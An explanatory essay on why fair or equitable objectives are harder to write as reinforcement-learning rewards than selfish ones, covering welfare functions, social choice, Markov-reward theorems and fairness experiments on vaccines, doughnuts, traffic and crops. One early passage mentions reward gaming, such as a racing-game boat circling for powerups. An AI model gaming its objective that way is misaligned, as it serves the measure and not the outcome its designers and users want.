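# Why equitable behaviour is harder to specify as a learning objective than selfish behaviour

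## What a selfish objective and an equitable objective each have to specify

A learning objective is the quantity that training a machine-learning system is meant to increase. Someone has to specify it before training starts, as a formula or a procedure for producing scores. A selfish objective needs a number for how well one party does. An equitable objective needs a number for each party, a common scale for comparing those numbers, and a rule for when a gain to one party makes up for a loss to another. Economists and political philosophers debated such rules long before machine learning existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

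### Rewards, policies and proxies

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the parts of this process. At each step the system is in some state, such as a position on a game board or a set of queues at a road junction, and it takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The policy is the system's way of choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, to the return.

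Reuel and Ma note that designers usually tailor the reward to one objective, such as points in a game or gains on the stock market. A reward can also depend on outcomes for many people, but an ordinary reward is a single number, so the designer must first decide how to combine those outcomes into one figure. In addition, some fair patterns over time cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state and action.

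Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they optimise a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* collects examples, including a boat in a racing game that spun in circles picking up "powerups" instead of following the track, and universities that turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. Both objectives served a single party and were easy to write.

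Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, uses the term outer misalignment for a mismatch between the objective designers write and the behaviour they want. Removing that mismatch is the outer alignment problem. Winning at chess has an obvious score, but according to Ngo no simple metric captures morality or cooperation. A metric could be missing for two different reasons. The concept may be vague, as "a comfortable ride" is even for one passenger. Or it may involve several people whose interests conflict, in which case knowing perfectly what each of them wants would still not be enough to define the metric.

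### Three uses of the word "selfish"

In a simulation with several learning agents, researchers call an agent selfish when its reward counts only its own payoff, even if the program has no interests of its own. An assistant that books travel for one customer is selfish in another sense, because its objective counts that customer's interest and leaves out everyone else who wants the same seat. When a company trains software to raise its own revenue, the objective is selfish on the company's behalf.

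*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment for software that acts for a person or a company. Direct alignment means the system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of any harm to other people. Social alignment means it pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The two differ in their treatment of externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

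In Korinek and Balwit's example, a man called Mark trains a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model does so, and political polarisation rises. If the news dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he carries on regardless, the same system has succeeded at direct alignment but failed at social alignment. "Operator" here means whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which on a social network is the company. A user may be an outsider who bears the externalities, so one user's interest and one organisation's metric need separate names.

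Direct alignment need not be selfish. If an operator cares about everyone else as much as about themselves, a system that does what the operator wants is also socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit add that this altruist becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society prefers or if those preferences change. An objective is also selfish or equitable only relative to a particular group of people. For example, software that serves the shared interest of a corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers is socially aligned at the level of the corporation, even if it takes customers from a rival.

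*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that giving each person their own well-behaved assistant would not let designers do without the list, because systems that each pass as aligned can still do harm as a group. The paper acknowledges that the experiments it cites use different notions of alignment and that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so for now the point rests more on the argument than on the experiments.

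### What somebody has to decide

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes aligning an AI system as a problem of social choice when the system's decisions affect more than one person, because somebody has to reconcile their differing preferences. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that designers have to decide at the outset whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answer would depend on how they had set up the process. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote through a process in which only men could vote. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make the same objection to methods that train systems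 on many people's preferences, arguing that these methods only move the moral choices, often to somewhere harder to see.

A more detailed list has six questions: who counts, what to measure, how to compare people, what baseline or entitlement to apply, how to combine payoffs, and what period to cover.

A selfish objective only has to name the one party whose interests count. An equitable objective has to specify which parties count, and that can be hard. Seth Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. Driving faster suits the occupants, while driving slower saves energy, which suits almost everyone else. One study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, nobody else's preferences affect it. The others who might count include not only other road users but also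 children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), future generations and animals.

Selfish and equitable objectives both need something to measure. With several people, though, the measure has to mean the same thing for each of them, and philosophers have long disagreed about which measure to use, a dispute known as "equality of what". Pleasure is hard to compare from outside. Satisfied desires are easier to compare, but that measure favours people with expensive tastes and gives too little to people who have learned to want little. Even when everyone agrees on the quantity, the result can depend on how it is measured. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the measured rates ranged from −6%, meaning people value the future above the present, to infinity, meaning they give it no value at all.

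Economists have disagreed most deeply about whether one person's well-being can be compared with another's. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that comparing different people's utilities (their payoffs in terms of well-being) "has no meaning". John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that it does, and that society should add utilities up, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that a designer has no rigorous basis for simply adding different people's utilities, but that an objective that does not combine them can represent the values of only one person.

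Fairness often concerns gains, which have to be measured from some starting point. John Nash's theory of bargaining measures each party's gain from the outcome without an agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Critics object that a party with little to fall back on starts in a weak position and stays there. *Quantifying Inefficiency* reports that Kaneko and Nakamura instead start from one of the worst states imaginable for everybody, such as the death of all members of society. Other economists start from the principle that everyone is entitled to be at least as well off as under an equal split.

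A social welfare function combines people's payoffs into one number by which to rank outcomes. Arrow proved that no method can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, among them respect for unanimity and the absence of a dictator. Welfare functions avoid this problem by also using comparisons between people. Korinek and Balwit instead ask a system to respect only the rankings on which society generally agrees. That standard is reasonable, but it does not specify what the system should do when people disagree, and Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as the group grows.

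An equitable objective has to specify the period over which it compares payoffs. Two children who take turns on a swing are unequal at every moment but equal over the afternoon, so the choice of period can decide whether an arrangement is unfair at all. A selfish objective also needs a time span and a discount, but these affect only when the one party receives its rewards. The designer of an equitable objective also has to say whether the formula uses expected or actual payoffs. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets a prize, their expected payoffs are equal but their actual payoffs are not.

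*Be Considerate* (2021) expresses some of these decisions as parameters that a reward for the agent's own payoff doesn't need. To make an agent take account of others, its reward requires a set of guesses at what each other agent values, a probability for each guess and a "caring coefficient" for each of those agents. The paper also considers a term for whoever would be worst off.

### Four welfare functions and three policies

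Suppose that a designer can choose between three policies, each of which affects three people. Policy P gives them payoffs of 12, 6 and 0. Policy Q gives them 5 each. Policy R gives them 8, 6 and 3. Four welfare functions are common:

- The utilitarian total adds up everyone's payoffs and ignores their distribution.
- Maximin ranks outcomes by the payoff of whoever is worst off.
- Nash welfare multiplies everyone's payoffs.
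- Generalised Gini welfare sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest payoff. For R, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it comes to 3/2 + 6/3 + 8/6, or 4.83.

| Objective | P = (12, 6, 0) | Q = (5, 5, 5) | R = (8, 6, 3) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's own payoff | 12 | 5 | 8 | P |
| Utilitarian total | 18 | 15 | 17 | P |
| Maximin | 0 | 5 | 3 | Q |
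| Nash welfare | 0 | 125 | 144 | R |
| Generalised Gini (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 4 | 5 | 4.83 | Q |
| Generalised Gini (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 5.1 | 5 | 5.3 | R |

P has the highest total, although it leaves person 3 with nothing. The total includes everyone's payoff, but it is not an equitable objective in the sense used here because it does not depend on who gets what. Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, ranks R above Q because it depends on proportional changes. Moving from Q to R raises person 1's payoff by 60% and person 2's by 20%, and cuts person 3's by 40%, which multiplies the product by 1.6 × 1.2 × 0.6, or about 1.15.

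Agreed principles of fairness rule out some formulas but do not pick out a single one. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with Reuel and Ma's survey, proposes three principles. First, people who are alike for the purpose at hand should be treated alike. Second, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if it does not reverse their order (the Pigou-Dalton principle). Third, an outcome that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is an improvement. The utilitarian total fails the second principle because a transfer leaves the sum unchanged. Maximin fails the third because it ranks (1, 2, 5) level with (1, 3, 6). Generalised Gini welfare satisfies all three with any weights that are positive and strictly decreasing.

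Both sets of weights in the table do so. With one set the order is Q, R, P, and with the other it is R, P, Q, so that the equal division falls from first place to last. Two designers could accept every one of Weng's principles and disagree about every place in the ranking. Reuel and Ma describe another family of formulas, α-fairness, which puts the choice on a dial: a setting of 0 gives the total, a setting of 1 ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does, and very high settings approach maximin. Somebody still has to set the dial. (Rival statistical definitions of fairness, which compare error rates between groups, can conflict as well.)

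Weng explains that a weighted sum with a fixed weight for each named person is not enough, because some efficient compromises do not score highest under any weights. Suppose the options for two people are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With any positive weights, one of the lopsided options scores at least a quarter higher than the compromise. The compromise can score highest if the payoffs are sorted before they are weighted, as in generalised Gini welfare.

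A learning algorithm can optimise an equitable objective once someone has chosen the formula. Weng trained a traffic-light controller on a simulated junction with eight lanes, using generalised Gini welfare over the lanes' waiting times, and compared it with a controller that minimised the average wait. Over 20 runs, the average wait was about 1.5% longer with the Gini controller (427.05 time steps against 420.72), but waits were much more even between lanes. This was a preliminary test at one junction, and its setup had already settled most of the hard questions, since every party was a lane and every payoff was a wait measured in the same time steps. Counting lanes is still a decision about whose interests count, because a lane with three cars counts as much as a lane with thirty.

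### Changing one person's units

Now multiply person 3's payoffs by ten. Nothing need have happened to person 3. The record might simply have switched from centimetres to millimetres.

| Objective | P = (12, 6, 0) | Q = (5, 5, 50) | R = (8, 6, 30) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's own payoff | 12 | 5 | 8 | P |
| Utilitarian total | 18 | 60 | 44 | Q |
| Maximin | 0 | 5 | 6 | R |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 1,250 | 1,440 | R |
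| Generalised Gini (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 4 | 12.5 | 10.67 | Q |
| Generalised Gini (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 5.1 | 16.25 | 12.7 | Q |

Q now has the highest total instead of P, and maximin now selects R instead of Q. The selfish rankings are unchanged. Person 1 still does best under P, person 2 is still indifferent between P and R, and person 3 still does best under Q, though person 3's payoffs are now 50, 30 and 0 instead of 5, 3 and 0. A selfish objective needs no exchange rate between people, so an error in that rate cannot affect it.

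If person 3 really gets ten times as much out of each policy, then the rankings by total and by maximin should change. But the arithmetic is the same if the factor of ten comes only from the scale chosen for person 3's numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out which comparisons each formula presupposes. The total requires comparable units, so a gain of one must mean the same for everybody, but it does not matter where each person's zero lies. Maximin requires comparable levels, since one has to know who is worst off, but it does not use the size of anyone's gain.

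Changing the units of one party's reward does not change which outcome maximizes Nash welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that designers therefore need not tune the relative scales of different parties' rewards. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) similarly argues for using Nash welfare to measure how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. Rescaling one player's utility changes this measure when it is based on the utilitarian sum, but not when it is based on Nash welfare.

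Nash welfare has this immunity, but it multiplies gains over a baseline, so its ranking depends on where the baseline is set. The table sets it at zero for everyone. If person 3 would instead have had 2 without any policy, then under the original payoffs P leaves person 3 below the baseline and drops out. Q scores 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 and R scores 8 × 6 × 1 = 48, so Q replaces R as the choice. Insensitivity to scale can also look like a defect. If two people compete for a prize worth one dollar to one of them and ten dollars to the other, Nash's solution is a fifty-fifty lottery, just as it would be if the prize were worth one dollar to each.

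*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a different repair for the total, which is to give every person the same maximum and minimum. Suppose a designer does this by scoring each person's best available policy as 1 and their worst as 0. In the example, R then wins narrowly, with 2.03 against 2 for P and 1 for Q, and person 3's units no longer matter. Adding a fourth policy that gives the three people 0, 0 and 10 changes the winner. The new policy comes last by a wide margin, but it stretches person 3's scale, which lowers R's score to 1.97 and puts P, still on 2, in first place. The designer no longer has to choose units, but must still choose which options set the ends of each person's scale.

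### The claim under test

Selfish behaviour is easier to specify than equitable behaviour in only two senses. A designer who counts one party's payoff has fewer contested judgements to settle before the formula can rank the available policies, and changing the units in which one person's payoff is measured does not change that ranking.

An objective that is easier to write is not necessarily easier to achieve. The objective of winning at chess fits on one line, but programmers needed decades to build a machine that could beat the world champion. Conversely, a policy that gives everybody nothing achieves perfect equality at once. An objective that is easier to write is not necessarily safer, either. The boat that circled for powerups and Mark's recommendation model both had short objectives that served one party.

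The claim that equitable objectives are harder to specify than selfish ones could be wrong, or true only of some objectives. The utilitarian total counts everyone and can be written in one line once the payoffs share a unit, so an objective for a team of robots with a common score is no harder to write than one for a single robot. One person's interest, specified fully, is also much harder to write down than one company's revenue. Korinek and Balwit stress that human goals are often amorphous, and that people pursue several at once and weigh them against each other, partly without noticing. A designer who has to trade a user's health against the same user's enjoyment must therefore choose weights and scales even for a single person.

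## Sharing doughnuts and vaccines over time: fairness that an ordinary reward cannot express

A table of final outcomes leaves out the order in which things happened. Reinforcement learning produces outcomes one decision at a time, and it usually scores each decision with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and the action taken. Whether it is fair to give a child a doughnut depends on who got the earlier ones, which the state often doesn't record.

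### Eighty thousand doses for two countries

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a distributor that has four months to deliver 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B. The economical plan sends 20,000 doses to A in each of the first two months and 20,000 to B in each of the last two. The other plan sends 10,000 to each country every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so comparing only the final totals shows no difference. After two months, however, the economical plan has given A its full 40,000 doses and B none, even though early doses matter most.

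The frequency of the checks can therefore change the verdict. Suppose a designer scores each check by the number of doses, in units of 10,000, that the worse-supplied country has received so far, and then adds up the scores. The effect is easier to see with a third plan, which ships 20,000 doses to A and B in turn.

| Plan | Doses received by (A, B) after each month | One check, at the end | Check every two months | Check every month |
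|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | (2, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2), (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| In turn | (2, 0), (2, 2), (4, 2), (4, 4) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Equal shipments | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If fairness is checked only once, at the end, the three plans tie. If it is checked every two months, shipping in turn looks as fair as equal shipments, and only monthly checks distinguish all three plans. Alamdari and colleagues call a single check at the end long-term fairness and checks at fixed intervals periodic fairness. They also define anytime fairness, which is checked at every step, and bounded fairness, which is checked when a particular event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses.

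In the running example, three children share 24 doughnuts, handed out one at a time. Eight each is fair and a split of 6, 8 and 10 is not, and telling which happened requires counting the doughnuts each child received over the whole history. A single fairness score per check can also lose information. If one child is ahead on Monday and another on Tuesday, the scores record two unfair days. A designer who thinks the two days cancel out needs a separate tally for each child.

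Real programmes keep records of past allocations. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed for its member countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used these records as an input.

### A proof with two children

The difficulty already appears with two children, A and B, and ten doughnuts. There is one state and there are two actions, "give to A" and "give to B". A Markov reward for this problem consists of just two numbers, *a* for giving a doughnut to A and *b* for giving one to B, because nothing else varies. If A receives *k* of the ten doughnuts, the return is

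*ka* + (10 − *k*)*b* = 10*b* + *k*(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is larger than *b*, the return rises with *k*, so the best policy gives everything to A. If *b* is larger, the best policy gives everything to B. If the two are equal, every division earns the same return, whether each gets five or one gets all ten. So no choice of *a* and *b* makes the even split earn more than both extremes.

Discounting doesn't help, because the larger of the two numbers still adds more at every step. Randomising doesn't help either, because a policy that gives each doughnut to A with probability *p* earns an average of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* per doughnut, which never exceeds the larger of *a* and *b*.

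A's own interest is easy to express in the same setting, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The utilitarian total is also easy to express, with *a* = *b* = 1, and this reward is correctly the same for all divisions.

### Weighted sums only

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. Suppose that an environment has *k* Markov rewards, *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, one for each person, so that every policy has *k* expected returns. They define an objective as any rule that uses those *k* numbers to rank all the policies. Their Theorem 1 shows that a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking, in the same environment with the same states and discount, only if a weighted sum, *w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ, produces it.

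The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The expected return under any Markov reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of them. Suppose a single reward reproduces the objective's ranking. The objective depends only on the *k* returns, so two policies that agree on all *k* must also tie under the single reward. A linear function that stays fixed whenever *k* others do must be a weighted sum of them.

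Maximin is not a weighted sum, and Skalse and Abate show as a corollary that no Markov reward reproduces its ranking, with one exception. If the same person is worst off under every policy, maximin depends only on that person's return, so it becomes a one-party objective that the person's own reward expresses. The exception does not cover the two children, since either of them can end up with less.

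Apart from trivial cases, an ordinary reward also cannot express two other natural forms of a duty to several people: counting how many people reach an acceptable minimum, and maximising one party's return on condition that a second party gets at least a fixed amount. The theorem also applies to Nash welfare and generalised Gini welfare, because neither is a weighted sum.

Skalse and Abate point out that their theorem parallels the one Harsanyi used to argue for adding up utilities. Harsanyi assumed that each individual, and the group as a whole, ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent whenever every individual is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Skalse and Abate had to extend the argument because a learning system can produce infinitely many histories and a policy can bring about only some of the possible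 lotteries over them. A designer who combines several people's returns into one Markov reward for a standard learning algorithm has therefore already settled on some weighted sum, perhaps without considering any of Harsanyi's premises.

### Selfish objectives on the wrong side of the line

The theorem separates linear objectives from non-linear ones. The utilitarian total is linear, so a Markov reward can express it as easily as it expresses one person's payoff. But some objectives that concern only one party are non-linear.

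Risk aversion is the clearest example. A cautious person may choose a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the payoff, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot express this caution when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions the same way, then one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, and a logarithm does not have that form.

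The reason is similar to the problem with the doughnuts. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the gambler has already won, which a Markov reward does not record. A designer can sometimes get around the theorem, for example when possible histories branch like a tree and never rejoin. But this requires full, detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would stop working in a different one.

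Skalse and Abate discuss a third kind of instruction, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which concerns what remains possible regardless of what the system actually does. In any known environment, some Markov reward captures such an instruction, but unless the instruction is trivial, no single reward captures it in all environments. Even a robot that has one owner and affects nobody else could need all three kinds of instruction, so the claim that selfish behaviour is easier to specify cannot rest on what Markov rewards can express. It is still true, more narrowly, that the simplest selfish objective, more payoff for one party on average, is always linear, while an objective that depends on how payoff is distributed is linear only in special cases.

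### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 concerns the ranking of all policies. A designer might require only that the desired policy rank first. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other is enough. But the designer then has to know the fair policy in advance, which leaves little for the system to learn. Skalse and Abate also note that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

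Sharing with a single state fails even this weaker test. Without memory, an agent can share only by randomising. If an even chance is optimal under some reward, both actions must have the same value, so always giving to A is also optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

The theorem also does not measure how much goes wrong when a designer uses an approximation, a question Skalse and Abate leave to future work. A weighted sum might work well in some environments and badly in others.

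Most importantly, the theorem holds the set of states fixed. If the state also records who had the last doughnut, a reward of 1 for giving the next one to the other child makes taking turns the best policy. But this reward can't always distinguish equal splits from unequal ones. The sequences AABB and ABBB each change recipient once, so they earn the same reward, although the first gives each child two doughnuts and the second gives A one and B three. A reward could distinguish them if the state included each child's total.

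These results belong to a wider dispute over the reward hypothesis, the proposal that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that such rewards are enough, and Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that they are not. In their review, Skalse and Abate report that Abel and colleagues (2021) considered three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. For each meaning, they found a task that no Markov reward can express. Other researchers, including Bowling and colleagues (2022), worked out the conditions a preference must meet for a reward to represent it. They started with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice under risk and added others.

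One of those axioms is hard to reconcile with fairness. It implies that anyone who is indifferent between two prospects must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides between them. But if there were one doughnut and two equally deserving children, A and B, many people would be indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B, yet would think a coin toss fairer than either. The dispute is about whether that opinion is reasonable, and it would exist without machine learning.

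### Remembering

Alamdari and colleagues fix the problem by adding memory to the state. They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when two conditions hold. Each person's standing must take only finitely many values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to compute it in one pass through the history. A count that can grow forever fails the first condition. In practice episodes end, so a designer can store the counts, but the number of possible tallies may be very large. With five customers and up to 100 doughnuts, there are nearly 97 million, and a learner will encounter only a small fraction of them.

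Their algorithm, FairQCM, reuses each experience to cover more tallies. Suppose the server gives a doughnut to the second of three customers when the tallies are 3, 1 and 2. This choice has the same physical result whatever the earlier tallies were, so the algorithm can compute the reward it would have earned at 4, 3 and 3, and train on that invented experience as well as the real one. Alamdari and colleagues prove that under standard conditions the basic version, which stores its estimates in a table, converges to the best policy.

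They tested a neural-network version on a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. A doughnut allotted to an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step was the logarithm of the Nash welfare of the customers' doughnut counts so far, with one added to each count so that a single zero would not make the whole product zero. Over ten runs, FairQCM reached higher Nash welfare than the other learners, including one that stored the same counts without inventing experiences. A recurrent network, which learns what to remember, did better than some of the learners with hand-designed memories.

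A second test concerned loans. Four applicants belonged to two groups, whose initial chances of repayment were 0.5 and 0.9. The fairness score was the negative of the difference between the numbers of loans the two groups had received. Missing the bank's profit target brought a large penalty at the end of the episode, and lending to somebody who had not applied brought another. FairQCM again did best, and all the methods reached the required profit margin of 10%. Memory made the chosen measure of fairness learnable but did not make it a better measure. The memory contained only what the designers had decided to count, so the tally still recorded a loan as a benefit when the borrower defaulted, even though the default lowered the borrower's credit score by 0.1.

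### Forgetting on purpose

A complete tally of each person's past benefits keeps growing over time. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old benefits fade. At each step, the system multiplies a person's stored total by a factor below one and then adds the new benefit. If no benefit exceeds 1 and the factor is 0.99, the stored total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, whereas a complete tally could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. If both totals are rounded to whole units, the complete tally then has 100 times as many possible values for each person, and 10²⁰ times as many combinations for ten people.

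A simulation compared the two kinds of memory, the complete tally and the fading memory, by having ten agents compete for two items at each step. Two of the agents always had a high need, so a policy that looked only at immediate benefit would have favoured them permanently. Each learner trained for a million steps, in episodes that ranged from 100 to 10,000 steps. The complete tally worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps it produced no fairer results than a learner with no memory, while learners with fading memories still kept inequality low. A million steps is only 100 of the longest episodes, so more training might have helped the complete tally, though the learners with fading memories succeeded without it.

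The right speed of forgetting depended on the welfare function. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, which responds to every allocation. Maximin needed 0.99 and gave a sparser signal, since it changes only when the worst-off agent's position changes.

Forgetting also changes what the system treats as fair. With a factor of 0.99, a benefit loses half its weight after 69 steps. This seems right in an example from Kumar and Yeoh, where Alice is the only participant for ten steps and then Bob joins. A complete tally would give Bob nearly everything until he caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. But if Alice had kept Bob out, the same fading would gradually erase what she owed him. Kumar and Yeoh accept that complete records suit fields such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities matter. They support their method with psychological evidence that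 people give less weight to distant events, but this does not settle whether a system that distributes vaccines should do the same.

### Training with weights that move

Another repair changes the learning algorithm instead of the state. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, adapted three standard algorithms to generalised Gini welfare. Two of these, A2C and PPO, adjust a policy directly to raise its return. The adapted versions estimate each user's expected return and apply the Gini weights to each user's part of the adjustment. With two users and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the system at first learns mainly for the user who is behind, and the weights swap if that user overtakes the other. At any moment the algorithm follows a weighted sum, as Theorem 1 would allow, but no fixed weighted sum describes the whole of training.

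Siddique and colleagues tested the method in three simulations: a nature reserve with two species, a road junction with four approaches and a data centre with 16 computers sharing bandwidth. In all three, the adapted algorithms achieved higher Gini scores and less variation between the parties than the originals. Their average performance was usually worse, as expected, though the loss at the junction was limited.

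The two "users" in the nature reserve were sea otters and the abalone they eat, and their payoffs were scaled population densities. Which outcomes counted as balanced therefore depended on the scale the designer had chosen beforehand for comparing otters per square metre with abalone per square metre.

Siddique and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, for their objective, there is always an optimal policy that uses no memory, provided that it may randomise. Alamdari and colleagues argue that a fair policy may have to consult the whole history. Both are right, despite the apparent conflict, because the two groups apply the welfare function at different points.

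### A coin toss for all the doughnuts

If one coin toss decides which of the two children gets all ten doughnuts, each child's expected share is five, but one of them is certain to get nothing. A designer who uses maximin can apply it to the expected shares, or apply it to each possible result and then take the average.

| Arrangement | Lowest expected number | Expected lowest number |
|---|---|---|
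| Five each | 5 | 5 |
| Six for A, four for B | 4 | 4 |
| One coin toss for all ten | 5 | 0 |
| All ten for A | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows the welfare of expected returns, under which the coin toss is as good as an even split and better than a six-four split. The second shows expected welfare, under which the coin toss is as bad as giving everything to A. Neither column entirely matches common opinion. If a parent tossed a coin for all ten doughnuts, the loser would probably complain, but the complaint would be more justified if the parent had given them all to A without a toss.

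Siddique and colleagues chose to optimise the welfare of expected returns. A memoryless policy is enough for this objective because an independent coin toss for each doughnut gives both children the same expected return. Their adaptation of a third algorithm, DQN, optimises expected welfare instead, because the welfare of expected returns was hard to compute. For a concave welfare function, expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of expected returns, so the algorithm raises a lower bound on the real objective. In the table, expected welfare is as low as 0 when the welfare of expected returns is 5.

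Adding memory to the state solves the problem for only one of these objectives. For expected welfare, the state can include the tally, and the reward can be the change in welfare at each step. If the counts are 3 and 2, a doughnut for the second child raises the lower count and gives a reward of 1, while a doughnut for the first child gives 0. These rewards add up to the final welfare and are Markov over the enlarged state. No tally works for the welfare of expected returns, because an expectation depends on all the possible histories together, and Theorem 1 applies to the enlarged set of states exactly as it did to the original one.

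Under the objective in the first column, the coin toss is fair before it happens. Once the coin has landed in A's favour, A can expect ten doughnuts and B none, so a planner who applies the same objective again would want another toss. Siddique and colleagues show that, with discounted rewards, the policy that is fairest from the starting state may no longer be fairest from a later state. Standard methods that work backwards from the end of a problem depend on this never happening, so they don't apply directly.

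The distinction also causes trouble in newer work. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment. Yet in its central theorem, the system receives a reward for each change in welfare along a history, and these rewards add up to expected welfare. The paper treats the two quantities as equivalent, but they are not when outcomes vary by chance.

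The method is practical because it leaves a trained policy unchanged. It adds a second network that shifts the probabilities of the policy's actions according to what each party has received so far. This record matters because the fair action depends on it. If two parties have received 10 and 2 units, and the next action can give one more unit to either, any Gini weights favour the second party. If the totals were reversed, the same weights would favour the first, even if nothing else had changed.

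One test used a simulated farm in which the "parties" are four crops that regrow at different speeds. The table shows average results over the evaluation runs. "Gini" marks algorithms trained from the start on generalised Gini welfare, and "shaped" marks ordinary algorithms with the second network added afterwards.

| Algorithm | Total reward | Reward from the least harvested crop |
|---|---|---|
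| PPO | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO, shaped | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO, Gini | 483 | 52 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C, shaped | 695 | 0.02 |
| A2C, Gini | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN, shaped | 639 | 0.22 |
| DQN, Gini | 619 | 0.05 |

Specifying an equitable objective was evidently not enough to make an algorithm find an equitable policy. With PPO, Gini training raised the least harvested crop from almost nothing to 52, while the total fell by 31%. With A2C and DQN, the same welfare function did not help the least harvested crop. The added network raised the total in all three cases but barely changed the smallest harvest. It did better on the nature reserve, where the shaped policies were the most balanced of all.

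Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, address a different limitation, that a designer has to fix the weights before training. They train one network to supply a fair policy for each of many possible weightings. Somebody still has to choose the weights, but can wait until the people affected have seen the options. They also report that policies can become fairer when they keep track of accumulated rewards and when they randomise.

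### Axioms for a product, and the price of learning it

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, try to settle the choice of welfare function itself. They propose four axioms for ranking policies by people's expected returns:

- A policy that is better for somebody and worse for nobody must rank higher.
- Swapping people's names must not change the ranking.
- If one policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two must match it exactly.
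- The ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio between each person's returns under the two.

If every state offers at least four actions, Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms, apart from rescalings that leave the ranking unchanged. Maximin fails the first and last axioms, and generalised Gini welfare fails only the last.

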